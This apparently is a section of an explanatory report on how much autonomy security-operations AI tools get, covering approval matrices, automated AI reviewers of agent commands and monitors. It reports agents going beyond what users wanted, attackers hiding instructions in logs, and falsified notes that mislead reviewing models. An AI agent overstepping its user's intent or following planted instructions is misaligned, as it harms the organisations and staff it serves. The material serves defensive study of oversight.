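Zeltser sets the level of autonomy separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The five levels run from no AI involvement to AI that acts alone and has its work audited later. Isolating a laptop counts as writing, because the AI can reconnect it directly. Quarantining a file counts as deleting, even if the tool has an undo button, because restoring the file depends on a saved copy that may have expired.

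In the sample row for isolation, which uses invented values, an analyst approves each isolation. The head of incident response must approve isolating any server or more than five workstations. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the AI may isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval when its confidence is high. Two false isolations in a quarter are a reason to require approval again. The AI must also ask for approval again if nobody renews the row by its expiry date.

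Expiry is a good safeguard against authority that everyone has forgotten, and Agent-Lock has no equivalent for its main rules. The quarterly test is weaker because it counts mistakes regardless of the number of isolations. Two mistakes in 200 isolations is a 1% error rate, but two in 10 is 20%. Even a quarter with no mistakes in 10 isolations is compatible with a true error rate of about 26%. A better test would set the target as a rate and require a minimum number of cases.

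The test also requires far more accuracy than the act-first formula. With a threshold of 2.4%, isolating laptops first is worthwhile even if most of the isolations are mistakes, provided release really takes half an hour. A SOC manager might still prefer Zeltser's stricter standard, because employees who are disconnected for no reason will lose patience with the SOC, and the formula doesn't account for that.

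The two approaches work well together because the matrix can record that the AI may isolate up to five workstations, and software like Agent-Lock can enforce that limit. AWS recommends using fixed rules for the final risk classification. A language model that reads the same logs as the agent might also follow instructions an attacker has hidden in them and label a dangerous request as low-risk.

### Is approval too slow?

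Some security leaders consider human approval a liability. In *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, Witts (2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defenses against attacks by AI agents. Witts also reports that a breach can take as little as thirty seconds. An analyst who needs three minutes to judge a request can't stop a breach that fast.

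Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that AI should detect and fix threats without waiting for approval at every step. Aubley runs Sevii, which sells autonomous defense, but still proposes requiring human approval for isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that leaders at a security conference similarly favored automating reversible, high-volume tasks and keeping approval for high-risk actions.

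The disagreement is therefore mostly about which systems should require approval before action. The case for acting immediately is strongest for laptops, because an attacker can use the waiting time to reach more valuable machines and a mistake does little harm. Approval is most justified for systems that thousands of people need, where an automated mistake can do as much damage as an attack, and just as quickly.

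Automatic action isn't always better against a fast attack, because *D* includes only the harm that the attacker does between when the tool could act and when a person approves. If an attacker copies everything of value in thirty seconds and the tool needs two minutes to detect it, waiting another three minutes for approval adds very little harm. Automation prevents the most harm when an attack continues for minutes or hours after detection, as when malware spreads from one laptop to the next.

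A SOC can also split the response. The tool could immediately block the domain controller's connection to one suspicious address, which disrupts few people, and ask for approval to isolate the whole server. The milder action lowers *F*, and if it slows the attacker, it also reduces the harm from waiting for approval.

### Can a second AI review the request?

In the planted test with 1,053 commands, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89%, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. Its rate stayed the same however long the session was. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, so adding their judgment would have raised the combined rate only to 89.6%.

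The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but real mistakes can be subtler. In an earlier evaluation, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it blocked only 0.4% of routine actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite a colleague's work. The company says this reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

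The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its searches. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removed the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. A SOC would find this harder to copy, because a reviewer that can't see any logs can't tell whether the laptop is under attack. It could still check whether the target is a domain controller, or run a few searches of its own.

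A second AI that reads the first tool's claims may be misled by false ones. Liu and Gao tested this by giving language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. They falsified some of the notes, describing a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

In 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations, false assurances lowered the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. It searched for and found checks that it was told were missing, but usually accepted claims that a check was present.

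When asked only to verify the notes, in a separate step, the model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In a test on new code, giving the auditing model the results of this step raised its accuracy on flawed code with false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the improvement was half as large and could have been due to chance. Instructions to treat the notes with suspicion worked well at first, but most of the benefit disappeared on new examples.

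These were audits of C and C++ code, so the exact figures won't apply to a SOC. But an approval request contains assurances that isolation affects one person, that the release procedure works and that the machine isn't critical. An AI reviewer that accepts these statements would approve isolating a domain controller mislabeled as a laptop. The SOC could run a separate check on each statement, looking up the device in the inventory and the date of the last release test, and show the reviewer any contradictions.

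Some of this checking doesn't need a language model. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. With one agent, it reduced test runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. When part of the activity record was missing and the monitor blocked everything it couldn't judge, the agent completed only 77% of the legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing.
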